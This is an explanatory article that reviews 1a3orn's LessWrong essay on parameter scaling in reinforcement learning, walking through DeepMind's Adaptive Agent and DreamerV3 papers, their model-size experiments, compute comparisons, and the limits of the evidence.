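# 1a3orn's "Parameter Scaling Comes for RL, Maybe" and DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

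## What the post claimed and why larger RL models were news

*Parameter Scaling Comes for RL, Maybe* is an essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn on whether reinforcement learning (RL) agents improve when their neural networks get bigger. RL trains an agent by trial and error to collect more reward from an environment. The essay appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong, whose *Scaling Laws* index dates it to 24 January 2023. Language models had improved steadily as they grew, but RL agents mostly had not. 1a3orn argued that two papers published that month by DeepMind, Alphabet's London AI laboratory, showed RL agents starting to do the same.

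One paper introduced Adaptive Agent (AdA), which learns unfamiliar tasks in a simulated 3D world within a few tries. The other introduced DreamerV3, which learns a model of its surroundings and practises inside it. Most of the charts come from the AdA paper, but the post's argument relies on both papers. 1a3orn had explained RL papers to outsiders before. An earlier essay, *EfficientZero*, is a long step-by-step account of an agent that beat the median human score on a set of Atari games after two hours of play.

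### Rewards, parameters and scaling laws

An RL agent interacts with an environment, such as a video game, in a loop. The environment gives the agent an observation and a number called the reward, the agent takes an action, and this repeats until the game ends. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Training aims to find a policy that earns the largest total reward over the whole game, which can mean giving up points now for more points later. In modern agents, a neural network computes the policy. The network's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and the number of parameters is the model's size. Parameter scaling means improving performance by enlarging the network rather than training the same network for longer.

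Language-model researchers had a formula for what extra size buys. In the basic form given in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the error L of a network with N parameters is

L(N) = L∞ + A · N^(−a)

Here L∞ is an error floor that no amount of scale removes, and A and a are positive constants that researchers fit to experiments. The removable error, which is the part above the floor, is proportional to N^(−a). If a is 0.1, a network ten times larger has about 21% less removable error, and halving that error takes a network about a thousand times larger. The removable error follows a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes. The amount of data or computation can replace N. The formula is fitted to a tested range, though, and the slope can change between settings.

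Kaplan and colleagues established the pattern for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), using networks from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion. They also found that a network's shape hardly mattered. With the parameter count fixed, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 barely changed the error. A developer could therefore scale up a model by adjusting little more than its parameter count. A few months later OpenAI released GPT-3, which was 117 times larger than its predecessor, according to Gwern's *scaling hypothesis*.

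A second formula described how to divide a fixed computing budget between parameters and training text. The computation needed to train a language model is roughly C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, so increasing one means reducing the other. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes how two research teams had fitted the best split as powers of the budget, with N growing as C^b and D as C^(1−b). If b is one half, a developer with a hundred times the budget should use ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text. RL had no general rule of this kind, only fits for particular board games.

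### Small networks, enormous training runs

Language models were far larger than RL agents. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and Chinchilla, a later DeepMind language model, had 70 billion. The largest mostly-RL agent that 1a3orn knew of before the new papers was OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2. It had 158 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II player, had 139 million, and most others had well under 50 million.

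Lack of money does not explain why RL models had stayed small. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reported that OpenAI Five trained for ten months before it beat the world champions. Its network was 20 times larger than that of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, but it trained for 25 times as long and used 50 to 150 times as much data in each training step, so most of the extra effort went into experience. 1a3orn estimates that AlphaStar used only slightly less computation than GPT-3, and that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's self-taught successor, used more.

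RL developers spent this computation either on playing more games or on going back over old ones. MuZero, a DeepMind agent that learns a model of its environment and searches through possible moves inside that model, has a variant called Reanalyse that uses the second method. Reanalyse stores past games, returns to positions in them as the network improves, runs a new search from each, and trains on the results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the old observations and actions stay the same while the training targets improve.

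Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of training on revisited games across 57 Atari games in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*. With 99.5% of its training targets coming from revisited games, MuZero reached a median score of 127% of the human level after 20 million frames of play. It reached 1,006% with 200 million frames and 1,332% with 2 billion, using the same total computation each time. They remarked that steady gains in score took exponentially more data, much as in language models. RL therefore already had fairly orderly scaling curves for experience, but curves that orderly for network size came from narrow cases such as simple board games.

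### How strong was the evidence that bigger was worse?

According to 1a3orn, the networks were small because enlarging them had generally not made agents better and had sometimes made them worse. The post gives two examples, MuZero Reanalyse on some tasks and a plain SAC agent. Both examples are real but narrower than they sound.

The MuZero claim matches a table in the paper by Schrittwieser and colleagues, who varied the network's width from 32 to 512 units per layer on four simulated control tasks. On the simplest task, swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart, the score fell from 605 with the narrowest network to 259 with the widest. On a swimming task, the score improved up to 256 units, where it reached 615, then dropped to 458 at 512 units. Width made little difference on a walking task. The researchers blamed overfitting, meaning that a large network memorises a small dataset instead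 of learning from it. The pole task had only 40 recorded episodes, and the agents learned entirely from stored recordings, without acting during training. Too little data for the size of the network would also hurt a language model, so if this table is what 1a3orn had in mind, it is weak evidence of a difficulty specific to RL.

Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) is a standard algorithm for continuous control, such as moving a robot's joints. In *Training Larger Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Ota, Jha and Kanezaki trained SAC agents to move a simulated four-legged robot. Adding more layers of 256 units made the agent worse, but widening a two-layer network, up to 2,048 units per layer, made it consistently better. Their plots of the training error suggested this was because the deep network's error surface was jagged, while the wide network's was close to a smooth bowl. Other results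 from the period were also mixed. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (2019), bigger SAC networks learned faster and scored higher on three robot tasks. In *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization* (2021), going from two hidden layers to four helped on some of 15 control tasks and hurt on many others.

In RL before 2023, the effect of a larger model therefore depended on how it was enlarged. Extra parameters helped or harmed the SAC agent depending on whether they added depth or width, whereas Kaplan and colleagues could reshape a language model with little effect. "Bigger is worse" is too strong a summary, but this evidence supports 1a3orn's more careful claim that RL lacked a way to scale up model size and *reliably* improve performance.

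There are reasons to expect RL to be harder to scale. A language model learns from a fixed body of text, but an RL agent gathers its own data, so an agent that learns badly also collects worse data. Many agents also train partly on their own predictions of future reward (bootstrapping), so errors can compound. In October 2021, LessWrong user axioman's *Proposal* for measuring scaling laws in RL had already named exploration and bootstrapping as possible complications. Progress is also hard to measure. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023), published a week after 1a3orn's post, pointed out that an agent's reward need not change smoothly as the agent improves. In a game that awards points only for winning, for example, an agent may improve for a long time while its score stays at zero.

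The puzzle also persisted after the post. *Mixtures of Experts Unlock Parameter Scaling for Deep RL* (Obando Ceron, Sokar and colleagues, 2024) still described scaling laws for RL as elusive and said that extra parameters often hurt an agent's final performance.

### The large agents that 1a3orn set aside

1a3orn left out of the comparison some much larger agents that did improve with size. DeepMind's Gato, with 1.2 billion parameters, learned by copying expert behaviour across many tasks. Multi-Game Decision Transformers learned Atari games from recorded play. PaLM SayCan used a language model to choose actions for a robot. 1a3orn also left out RL from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to give answers that people prefer.

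1a3orn excluded them because none has to balance exploration against exploitation. An agent that has found a way to earn ten points must decide whether to keep doing that or try something new that might earn a hundred or nothing. It needs to explore to get beyond mediocre results, but if it always explores, it never uses what it has learned. A model that copies recordings doesn't face this choice, because the recordings determine what it sees. Like a language model, it is trained to predict, so it would not be very surprising if it scaled like one. *Scaling Laws for Pre-Training Agents and World Models* later supported this, reporting that imitation learning on stored data follows the same types of power law as language modelling.

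The exclusion works well for Gato and the Decision Transformers but less well for RL from human feedback, where the language model produces its own answers and learns from a reward. Exploration is far easier there because the model can already write, but some of the problem remains. 1a3orn also didn't apply the exclusion quite evenly. The MuZero result discussed above came from stored recordings too, so excluding Gato as evidence for scaling means that result shouldn't count against it either.

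People disagree about what counts as RL scaling. Gwern's reading list, *‘RL scaling’ directory*, includes Gato, Multi-Game Decision Transformers, SayCan and InstructGPT (OpenAI's model trained on human feedback) alongside DreamerV3. How well 1a3orn's forecast has aged depends on whether the reader counts RL applied to language models or only agents that learn from scratch in an environment.

### From two papers to a forecast

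1a3orn begins by arguing that because larger language models were predictably better, a company could improve performance by spending money on engineers and chips. This part is well supported. The AI researcher Sam Bowman makes the same point from the investor's side in a passage Willison (2023) quoted that April. He writes that scaling laws let a team propose a training run costing many millions of dollars with reasonable confidence that it will produce something valuable.

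1a3orn also wrote that RL had lacked both reliable gains from size and any theory for dividing computation between a larger model and longer training. Both claims are roughly right, but the first needs the qualifications above, and the second needs one too. In 2022, researchers had found that playing strength in the board games Connect Four and Pentago followed a power law in parameter count, and also in computation when the network was the best size for the budget. RL lacked a rule that held beyond such cases. 1a3orn took the lack of gains as a sign that nobody had yet found the right way to do RL, but called this an intuition. The post compared RL to language modelling in the days of LSTMs, an older kind of network, before the Transformer design arrived and the straight lines appeared on the charts. The analogy is suggestive, but no experiment in the post tests it. RL might instead be a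 collection of different problems with no single right method.

In the new papers, larger versions of both AdA and DreamerV3 scored higher. 1a3orn judged the two papers the strongest case so far for parameter scaling in RL because they used large networks (the biggest in each had over 150 million parameters) and many or varied environments. 1a3orn also credited earlier work, including a recent paper arguing that agents like AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game player, had far too few parameters for the computation devoted to them.

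The post's remaining claims are conditional. If parameter scaling works across RL generally, and works notably better than training longer, then developers could spend money on larger models to get better RL agents, as they already had with language models. If those agents also became economically useful, large-scale investment would be very likely to follow. The comparison with longer training is the easiest condition to overlook. A bigger network costs more to run at every step, so outperforming a smaller one after equal training time does not show that it was the better use of money.

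The "Maybe" in the title mostly reflects 1a3orn's doubts about how far the result would extend. 1a3orn accepted that the larger agents in the two papers had scored higher, but was unsure what law, if any, sets the ideal size of an RL model, whether such a law could hold across environments, whether scaling works only in complex environments, and how many teams outside DeepMind could reproduce something like AdA. GPT-2 had shown that scaling worked for language, and GPT-3 followed in a little over a year. 1a3orn asked whether either new paper had shown the same for RL and left the question open, guessing only that RL would still grow slowly compared with language models but become useful sooner than 1a3orn had previously thought.

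## How Adaptive Agent was trained and what larger size did for it

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) wanted an RL agent that could learn a new task without any change to its parameters, as GPT-3 does with text. Most of the post's scaling charts plot the score of their agent, AdA, on tasks it had never seen, after a few practice attempts. Whether size helped depends on what the tasks required, how the researchers scored them, and how much computation each model used.

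### A world with hidden rules

AdA trained in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world of uneven terrain and coloured objects such as cubes, spheres and pyramids. The agent sees through a first-person camera with a coarse resolution of 72 by 96 pixels. Each task sets a goal, such as holding a black cube or keeping two objects within a metre of each other. The agent gets reward for every frame in which the goal is met, so it gets more reward by reaching the goal sooner.

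Production rules, a kind of toy chemistry, make the tasks hard. Each rule consists of a condition and a list of new objects. When the condition is met (for example, a yellow sphere comes near a black cube), the objects involved vanish and the new ones appear. The player may see all of a task's rules, some of them, or none.

In a task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the player must hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. Under two hidden rules, one pair of objects turns into a black cube when they touch, and another pair vanishes. One object belongs to both pairs, so touching the wrong pair together destroys something the player needs. The terrain also has one-way drops and blocks much of the view. Even a skilled player can't know in advance which pair to try first, so the player has to experiment, remember the result, and do better next time.

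XLand 2.0 allows at least 10^40 tasks. The researchers generated 25 billion of them in advance by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. For each game, a program picked a goal and built a chain of one to four rules leading to it. It then added distracting objects and dead-end rules that could make the task unsolvable, so that an agent could not succeed by triggering every rule it could.

### Learning from memory

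A trial is one attempt at a task and lasts 10 to 40 seconds. A training episode consists of one to six trials at the same task. The world resets after each trial, but AdA's memory clears only at the end of the episode.

This arrangement is a form of meta-RL, in which training on many tasks teaches the agent how to learn a new one. Over billions of steps, ordinary RL adjusts AdA's parameters to increase reward across whole episodes, so AdA learns to try things out early and reuse what it discovers later. At test time the parameters stay fixed, so any improvement from one trial to the next comes from memory.

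The memory is a Transformer-XL, a type of Transformer that stores its internal states from earlier steps and uses them when processing new ones. At each step, AdA combines the camera image, the goal, the visible rules, its last action and reward, and the time remaining into a single list of numbers and feeds it to the Transformer. Each of the six layers keeps 300 past states. Each stored state already contains information from earlier steps, so the memory can in principle reach back 300 × 6 = 1,800 steps, or four minutes of play. A plain recurrent network of the same total size, which compresses its whole past into one running summary, could not adapt in XLand. Adding an attention mechanism to that network made up most of the difference.

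The Transformer's output feeds Muesli, a DeepMind RL algorithm inspired by MuZero. A small recurrent network predicts the reward, the value (expected future reward) and the best action probabilities for the current step and the next four. Muesli trains these predictions by reducing three errors, each summed over i = 0 to 4:

reward error = Σ (r̂ᵢ − rₜ₊ᵢ)²

value error = Σ (v̂ᵢ − Gₜ₊ᵢ)²

policy error = Σ KL(π*ₜ₊ᵢ ‖ π̂ᵢ)

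The hats mark predictions made at step t. r is the reward received, G is an estimate of future reward based on what happened afterwards, and π* is an improved version of the current policy that gives more probability to actions that look better than average. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Muesli judges actions by looking one step ahead with its learned model, instead of searching as MuZero does. For the first four billion steps, AdA also learns to imitate a smaller, already trained agent.

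### Picking tasks at the edge of ability

Most randomly chosen tasks are too hard or too easy to teach AdA anything, so the researchers tried two ways of choosing better ones. One, no-op filtering, runs AdA ten times on a candidate task and compares its results with those of a policy that does nothing. The task goes into training only if the do-nothing policy scores badly, AdA has not already mastered the task, and AdA's results vary between runs and differ from the do-nothing policy's.

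The alternative, prioritised level replay, keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks on which AdA's predictions of future reward are least accurate in the last trial. A large error after the agent has had time to practise suggests that it still has something to learn. Both methods strongly outperformed random selection, and prioritised level replay did best.

The main single-player agent used prioritised level replay and had 353 million parameters, 169 million of them in its Transformer. It trained for 100 billion steps. Training the agent and its teacher used 64 of Google's TPUv3 chips for about five weeks, and the agent was still improving when training ended.

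### What the scores measure

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 tasks that they had kept out of training. These came from the same generator as the training tasks but used new worlds and new combinations of goals and rules. The available reward varies from task to task, so the researchers converted it to a score:

score = reward in the last trial ÷ best last-trial reward of a fine-tuned AdA

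The fine-tuned AdA is a copy that received extra training on the test tasks themselves. An agent scores 1 by matching that copy and above 1 by beating it. If the copy plays a task badly, a high score on that task doesn't show that the agent plays it well.

AdA learned during the tests. It scored above 0.8 on 40% of the tasks with one trial and on 72% with thirteen, according to the version Bauer and colleagues published at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The score at the 20th percentile, which four-fifths of the tasks match or exceed, rose from 0.04 to 0.61. AdA had never trained with more than six trials, so it was also adapting over longer episodes than it had practised.

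AdA's first-trial scores were almost identical whether it had one trial or eight, though it can see how many trials remain. A good planner might give up some reward in the first of eight trials to gather information for the other seven. AdA does experiment, but there is no sign in this test that it gives up early reward to do so. Bauer and colleagues note that this might be the best strategy in XLand, or a flaw in training, which rewarded every trial and discounted later rewards. 1a3orn had treated the trade-off between exploring and exploiting as central to RL, but AdA may face only a mild form of it.

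### AdA against human players

The researchers also built 30 single-player tasks by hand, including Wrong Pair Disappears, and recruited 100 people to play them. Each person first completed 23 practice tasks. Because people remember earlier episodes, each person played each task only once, with one, two, three, five or eight trials. This gave about 19 results for every combination of task and trial count.

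Both AdA and the human players improved with more trials, and on most tasks AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the players'. This supports the "human-timescale" claim in the paper's title. Comparing absolute scores is harder because the players reported lag, which may have lowered their results. To allow for this, the researchers also rescaled each set of scores against its own best. This is a reasonable way to compare how fast AdA and people improve, but it removes information about who plays better.

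People also solved a few tasks that AdA could not. In Spacer Tool, the player must bring two objects together, but lifting them or touching them with the avatar's body destroys them. The solution is to push them with a third object. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand's training tasks. Neither fine-tuning AdA nor letting it watch a human expert solve the task first fixed the problem. However, AdA could solve a version of Small Workstation, a task of combining objects on top of a plateau, that the human players could not, probably because it demands such precise control. The paper's website includes videos of tasks on which AdA fails or barely adapts.

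### Seven sizes of the same agent

For the size experiment, the researchers trained seven versions of AdA, with 6, 23, 42, 57, 75, 169 and 265 million Transformer parameters. Each trained for 75 billion steps on the pool of 25 billion tasks, with no-op filtering and the same teacher. All seven had six layers and differed only in width, because extra layers would have lengthened the agent's memory. Ota and colleagues had already found that they could widen a SAC agent without making it worse.

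Larger versions scored higher. By the chart readings in *Parameter Scaling Comes for RL, Maybe*, going from the smallest to the largest raised the median score from 0.49 to about 0.65 with one trial, and from 0.77 to 0.95 with thirteen. Bauer and colleagues plotted the shortfall (one minus the score) against model size on logarithmic axes and got roughly straight lines, the same power-law pattern as in language models:

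1 − score = B · N^(−b)

N is the number of Transformer parameters and B is a constant. The exponent b follows from the two ends of each line:

b = ln(shortfall of small model ÷ shortfall of large model) ÷ ln(265 ÷ 6)

The shortfall fell from 0.51 to 0.35 with one trial, which gives b ≈ 0.10, and from 0.23 to 0.05 with thirteen, which gives b ≈ 0.40. Doubling the Transformer's size would then cut the shortfall by about 7% with one trial and 24% with thirteen. Each exponent is calculated from two chart readings, not taken from a fit that the researchers published.

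The exponents are also fragile. If the top score were 0.94 or 0.96 instead of 0.95, the thirteen-trial exponent would be about 0.35 or 0.46. If the best achievable score were 1.05, which is possible under the fine-tuned yardstick, the exponent would drop to 0.27. Median scores also varied across five copies of the 23-million version trained from different random starting points, with a standard deviation of up to 0.04. That is nearly as large as the biggest model's remaining shortfall, and DeepMind trained only one copy of each size. Noise of that size can't explain the gain from 0.77 to 0.95, but the exact slope is uncertain.

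Bauer and colleagues concluded that size particularly helps an agent adapt, because the lines on their logarithmic chart are steeper with more trials. 1a3orn likewise wrote that the benefit comes mostly with multiple trials. This conclusion depends on how the gains are measured. In plain score, the larger model gained almost as much with one trial (0.16) as with thirteen (0.18). As a share of the room left for improvement, however, the gain was nearly four-fifths with thirteen trials and under a third with one. The logarithmic chart is the fairer measure if the last few points are the hardest to gain, which may well be true, but the plain score is also a reasonable one.

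The range of sizes was also modest. The Transformer ranged from 6 million to 265 million parameters, a factor of 44 or 1.6 orders of magnitude, though Bauer and colleagues describe the range as two to three orders. Counting all of AdA's parameters, the range is 41 million to 533 million, a factor of 13, and the same scores would give exponents of about 0.15 and 0.6. Kaplan and colleagues varied the size of their language models by a factor of about two million.

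### The same comparison with equal computation

The largest AdA used about 17 times as much arithmetic as the smallest over the same 75 billion steps, according to the researchers' figures for arithmetic per step. To see whether the larger size justified the extra arithmetic, they also compared the models after equal numbers of floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are individual additions and multiplications.

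Training AdA involves acting, in which the network chooses each move in the game, and learning, in which it processes the recorded play and updates its parameters. The researchers made one comparison with a total of 2.0 × 10^20 FLOPs for acting and learning combined, and another with 1.0 × 10^20 FLOPs for learning alone.

| Transformer parameters | Acting cost per frame (billion FLOPs) | Learning cost per frame (billion FLOPs) | Steps with equal total FLOPs | Steps with equal learning FLOPs |
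|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6M | 0.74 | 1.14 | 97 billion | 92 billion |
| 23M | 2.58 | 1.38 | 44 billion | 76 billion |
| 42M | 4.49 | 1.62 | 27 billion | 65 billion |
| 57M | 6.06 | 1.82 | 23 billion | 58 billion |
| 75M | 7.88 | 2.05 | 18 billion | 51 billion |
| 169M | 17.56 | 3.24 | 9 billion | 32 billion |
| 265M | 27.36 | 4.44 | 5 billion | 23 billion |

Models with around 57 million Transformer parameters did best at equal total FLOPs, and larger models did worse. With equal learning FLOPs, scores kept rising with size up to 265 million parameters, though less steeply than with equal steps.

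The two comparisons give different results because the compute needed for acting grows so quickly with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, compute per frame rises 3.9-fold for learning and 37-fold for acting. The 265-million-parameter model therefore got only 5 billion steps in the total-FLOP comparison, 4 billion of them under its teacher. It had barely begun to learn on its own, so its poor result is weak evidence of what a model of that size can do.

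Whether to count the compute used for acting depends on whether it is unavoidable. Bauer and colleagues only suspect that it reflects poor optimisation, because the network processes one step at a time when acting but 80 at once when learning. 1a3orn, however, reported poor optimisation as the cause.

The arithmetic supports 1a3orn's firmer reading. To consult a stored state, a Transformer first multiplies it by two grids of parameters, producing a "key" for finding the state and a "value" to read from it. In the standard Transformer-XL equations, which the survey *Efficient Transformers* (2020) sets out, the network computes these keys and values from the stored states on every pass. For the largest AdA, that means 300 states in each of six layers, two grids of 1,920 by 1,920 numbers, and two operations (a multiplication and an addition) for each number:

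300 × 6 × 2 × 1,920² × 2 ≈ 26.5 billion FLOPs

The measured compute for acting is 27.4 billion FLOPs per frame, so this recalculation appears to account for nearly all of it. Most of it is unnecessary, because the keys and values of old states stay the same until the parameters change. An agent that stored them would need roughly 0.8 billion FLOPs per frame. The same correction leaves 0.14 billion for the smallest model, so the largest model would use about six times as much compute to act as the smallest, rather than 37 times. Learning would then take up most of the compute at every size. The learning-only comparison is therefore probably the better guide to what a well-engineered AdA would show, although nobody ran that version.

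On that reading, AdA comes closer to meeting 1a3orn's condition that a bigger model should work better than longer training. With equal learning FLOPs, the largest model scored higher than the smallest despite training for a quarter as many steps. 1a3orn inferred that AdA would improve further beyond half a billion total parameters, which is plausible but goes beyond the data. The charts also don't provide the rule RL lacked for dividing computation between model size and training length, because a developer would need to know how the best size changes as the budget grows, and each comparison used just one budget.

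### Longer memory

Lengthening AdA's memory gave a clearer result. The researchers varied the number of stored states per layer in the 23-million-parameter version from 100 to 700, for a theoretical reach of 600 to 4,200 steps. Scores rose with memory length, again most steeply when the agent had many trials. Longer memory helped even when the whole episode already fitted, since scores on five-trial episodes, which take at most 1,500 steps, kept improving as the reach grew from 1,800 steps to 4,200. Bauer and colleagues suggest that it is easier for the Transformer to use a stored state directly than to recover old information from later states that summarise it.

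Acting also takes more compute with longer memory, about six times as much across this range. Longer memory still helped at equal total FLOPs, with the longest-memory agent training for 8 billion steps and the shortest-memory agent for 31 billion.

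## What larger models needed, and the second case, DreamerV3

The larger AdA agents benefited from more than extra parameters. Each agent in the size experiment began by imitating a teacher, drew its tasks from a pool of 25 billion, and trained on varied terrain. 1a3orn named all three as conditions for a large model to be worthwhile, and *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* has an experiment on each. 1a3orn's other example, DreamerV3, seemed to work without any of them.

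As in the size experiment, the researchers trained only one copy of each agent, so small gaps between neighbouring sizes could be chance.

### A teacher for the first four billion steps

AdA's early imitation of a smaller, already trained agent is a form of distillation. The teacher had 23 million Transformer parameters and had learned from scratch. During this phase the student chose its own moves. The researchers fed the same history to the teacher to get its probability for each action, and added an imitation error to the three errors that Muesli already reduces:

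imitation error = Σ KL(π̃ₜ₊ᵢ ‖ π̂ᵢ), summed over i = 0 to 4

Here π̃ₜ₊ᵢ is the teacher's set of action probabilities at step t + i, and π̂ᵢ is the student's prediction for that step, made at step t. The formula is Muesli's policy error with the teacher's choices as the target. Because the student does the acting, the teacher guides it in the situations it gets into, including ones the teacher would have avoided. After four billion steps, training drops the imitation error and continues with ordinary RL alone.

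To test the teacher's effect, the researchers trained agents with 23 million and 265 million Transformer parameters, with and without a teacher, on a mixture of one-player and two-player tasks. After 22 billion steps without a teacher, the large model did worse than the small one, but with a teacher it did clearly better than the small one. This reversal is the best evidence for any of the three conditions.

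1a3orn wrote that the large model learned "essentially nothing" without distillation. Bauer and colleagues make the weaker claim that it performed poorly compared with the much smaller model. The run was less than a third as long as the main experiment on model size, so it doesn't show whether the large model would eventually have caught up.

The comparison also gave the taught agents an advantage, since their teacher had already trained for 22 billion steps. The researchers ran a fairer test with the 23-million-parameter model. They used a copy of an agent after 25 billion steps to teach an identical new agent, and added the teacher's experience to the student's total. The student still ended up well ahead of the original agent, which had simply kept training. A third generation improved again, but by less.

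Bauer and colleagues suspect that an agent forms bad internal representations early in training and struggles to unlearn them, and that a student with a competent teacher avoids this. That would explain why starting again helps even when the model stays the same size. But nobody ran the fairer test on the 265-million-parameter model, so some of its gain may come from the teacher's extra experience.

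Every agent in the main size experiment had a teacher, so AdA's scaling curve is weak evidence of how size affects an agent trained without one. Training the teacher for 23 billion steps took about 0.9 × 10^20 FLOPs, at the computation per step given earlier for its size. That is nearly half the total budget in the equal-computation comparison, which excluded the teacher's training. Excluding it is fair between agents that share a teacher, but a developer starting from scratch would need that computation too.

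### More tasks to learn from

The researchers also compared the pool of 25 billion tasks with a smaller pool of 200 million, made from 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games. They trained agents of two sizes on each pool. The larger size had 75 million Transformer parameters. The post gives the smaller size as 28 million, but the paper's figure is 23 million.

Models of both sizes scored higher on unseen tasks after training on the larger pool, and the 75-million-parameter model gained more. The improvement was especially clear at the 20th percentile, on the tasks agents found hard. Bauer and colleagues concluded that large models are especially prone to overfitting a small pool. 1a3orn correctly noted that this effect looked milder than the other two.

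It is odd to call 200 million tasks a small pool, and the agents cannot have run out of them. Under no-op filtering, each task that entered training ran for 30 episodes, and even the shortest episode lasts 75 steps. An agent training for 75 billion steps could therefore get through at most

75 billion ÷ (30 × 75) ≈ 33 million tasks

and probably far fewer, since most episodes are longer. The things that repeated were the ingredients. With only 4,000 worlds, an agent would come back to the same terrain again and again with different goals and rules. If overfitting is the right explanation, the variety of worlds and games probably matters more than the headline number of tasks. The experiment also covers only two sizes and two pools, which is too few to say how much variety a model of a given size needs.

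### The empty room

In the third experiment, the researchers trained one group of agents in 4,000 different worlds and another in a single empty room. The room had the same kinds of goals, objects and production rules, but no terrain to climb or walk around. To keep the number of tasks similar, the researchers gave the room 5,000 different starting arrangements of objects. They then tested each group on unseen tasks of the kind it had trained on.

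Scores in the varied worlds kept rising up to the largest model, which had 75 million Transformer parameters, but scores in the empty room began to fall beyond 42 million. 1a3orn and the researchers both took this as evidence that scaling works well only in sufficiently complex environments.

However, the two groups had different teachers. The agents in varied worlds learned from the usual 23-million-parameter teacher. The agents in the empty room learned from the latest of more than six generations of agents, each distilled from the one before, going back to agents from the original XLand. Bauer and colleagues state in an appendix that they therefore cannot separate the effect of the teacher from that of task complexity, though they still call the results "indicative". The post leaves out this caveat, which is serious because the distillation experiment had just shown how much a teacher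 can change the effect of model size.

There are two further problems. First, the largest agent the paper lists for the empty room has 57 million parameters, so the decline appears to rest on one model trained once. Second, an empty room is less varied as well as simpler. Five thousand arrangements of objects on a flat floor match the other group's tasks in number but not in diversity, as the researchers acknowledge. Scores could have fallen because of the same overfitting they saw with the smaller task pool. An experiment with many different simple rooms, and the same teacher for both groups, would distinguish between these explanations.

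### How DreamerV3 learns

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, an RL agent meant to work on new problems without retuning. Specialists usually adjust an RL algorithm's many settings, or hyperparameters, for each problem, which gets expensive with large models. DreamerV3 used nearly all the same settings across more than 150 tasks. The main exceptions were the model size and how often it replayed old experience. It was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a hand-made sequence of easier tasks. Unlike AdA, it was trained separately for each task.

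DreamerV3 has three parts: a world model, a critic and an actor. The world model compresses each observation into a short code and keeps a running summary of the past. From the summary alone, it predicts the next code. From the summary and the code together, it reconstructs the observation and predicts the reward and whether the game will continue. Training reduces

world-model error = prediction error + 0.5 × dynamics error + 0.1 × representation error

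The prediction error covers the reconstruction, the reward and the end of the game. The dynamics error trains the model to predict the code that the next real observation produces. The representation error adjusts the codes to make them easier to predict, and has a smaller weight (a technique called KL balancing). Both errors stop counting below a small threshold, known as free bits, because the model could otherwise make its codes perfectly predictable by removing the information from them.

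The agent then practises inside this model. Starting from a situation in its stored experience, the actor picks actions and the world model predicts what follows, over a horizon of 16 steps. The critic estimates the reward beyond that horizon. The estimated return at each imagined step is

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁]

where r is the predicted reward, c is the prediction that the game continues, v is the critic's estimate, and γ = 0.997 makes later rewards count slightly less. The constant λ sets how far to follow the imagined rewards before relying on the critic. In the real game, the agent simply samples a move from the actor. It does no tree search, which is the main difference from MuZero.

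1a3orn wrote that the actor learns from gradients passed back through the world model. Because every part of the model is differentiable, the algorithm can calculate how a small change in an action would change the predicted value, and adjust the actor accordingly. This explanation is correct for continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint. For discrete actions, such as joystick moves, the 2023 agent used an older method called Reinforce, in which the actor tries actions inside the world model and becomes more likely to choose those that led to high returns. Atari games have discrete actions, so the mechanism that 1a3orn called key to the Dreamer papers was not used for the games on the post's size chart.

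### Larger Dreamers

That chart shows five versions of DreamerV3, with 8, 18, 37, 77 and 200 million parameters, playing Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man. 1a3orn read it as showing that the larger versions learned faster and levelled off at higher scores. Hafner and colleagues likewise report that final performance and data efficiency improved monotonically with size.

The larger versions were wider and deeper. The recurrent part grew from 256 units to 4,096, and the simple networks, including the actor and critic, went from one layer to five. AdA's designers had changed only the width, and extra depth had hurt the SAC agents that Ota and colleagues tested. DreamerV3 evidently tolerated more depth, although the chart can't show whether the depth helped.

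1a3orn acknowledged that two games are a small sample, and asked whether they are typical of Atari and whether Ms. Pac-Man gained more from size because it is the more complex game. 1a3orn also asked whether a larger model is a better use of computation than more replay, which means training more often on each stored step. DreamerV3 can also improve with more replay. Hafner and colleagues charted the gains from both but did not compare them at equal computation, so the post's condition that a bigger model should beat longer training went untested for DreamerV3.

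DreamerV3's settings may suit the largest model better than the smaller ones, which is another reason for caution that the post does not make explicit. The researchers had tuned the settings on two benchmarks, and on one of them, Atari, their standard agent was the largest version, with 200 million parameters.

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) later partly answered the first of 1a3orn's questions in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the journal version of the DreamerV3 paper. They trained models of six sizes, from 12 million to 400 million parameters, on Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, and on one task from DMLab, a set of three-dimensional navigation and memory problems. Larger models again scored higher and needed less play, with the learning rate and other settings held fixed.

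The result is considerably more convincing now that the pattern covers four games and a wider range of sizes. However, the researchers had changed the recurrent network and the optimiser and now used Reinforce for continuous actions as well, so this isn't an exact repeat. Crafter and DMLab are richer than Breakout, so they don't show whether size keeps helping in very simple environments. This comparison, like the first, did not hold computation equal.

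### Why did Breakout not behave like the empty room?

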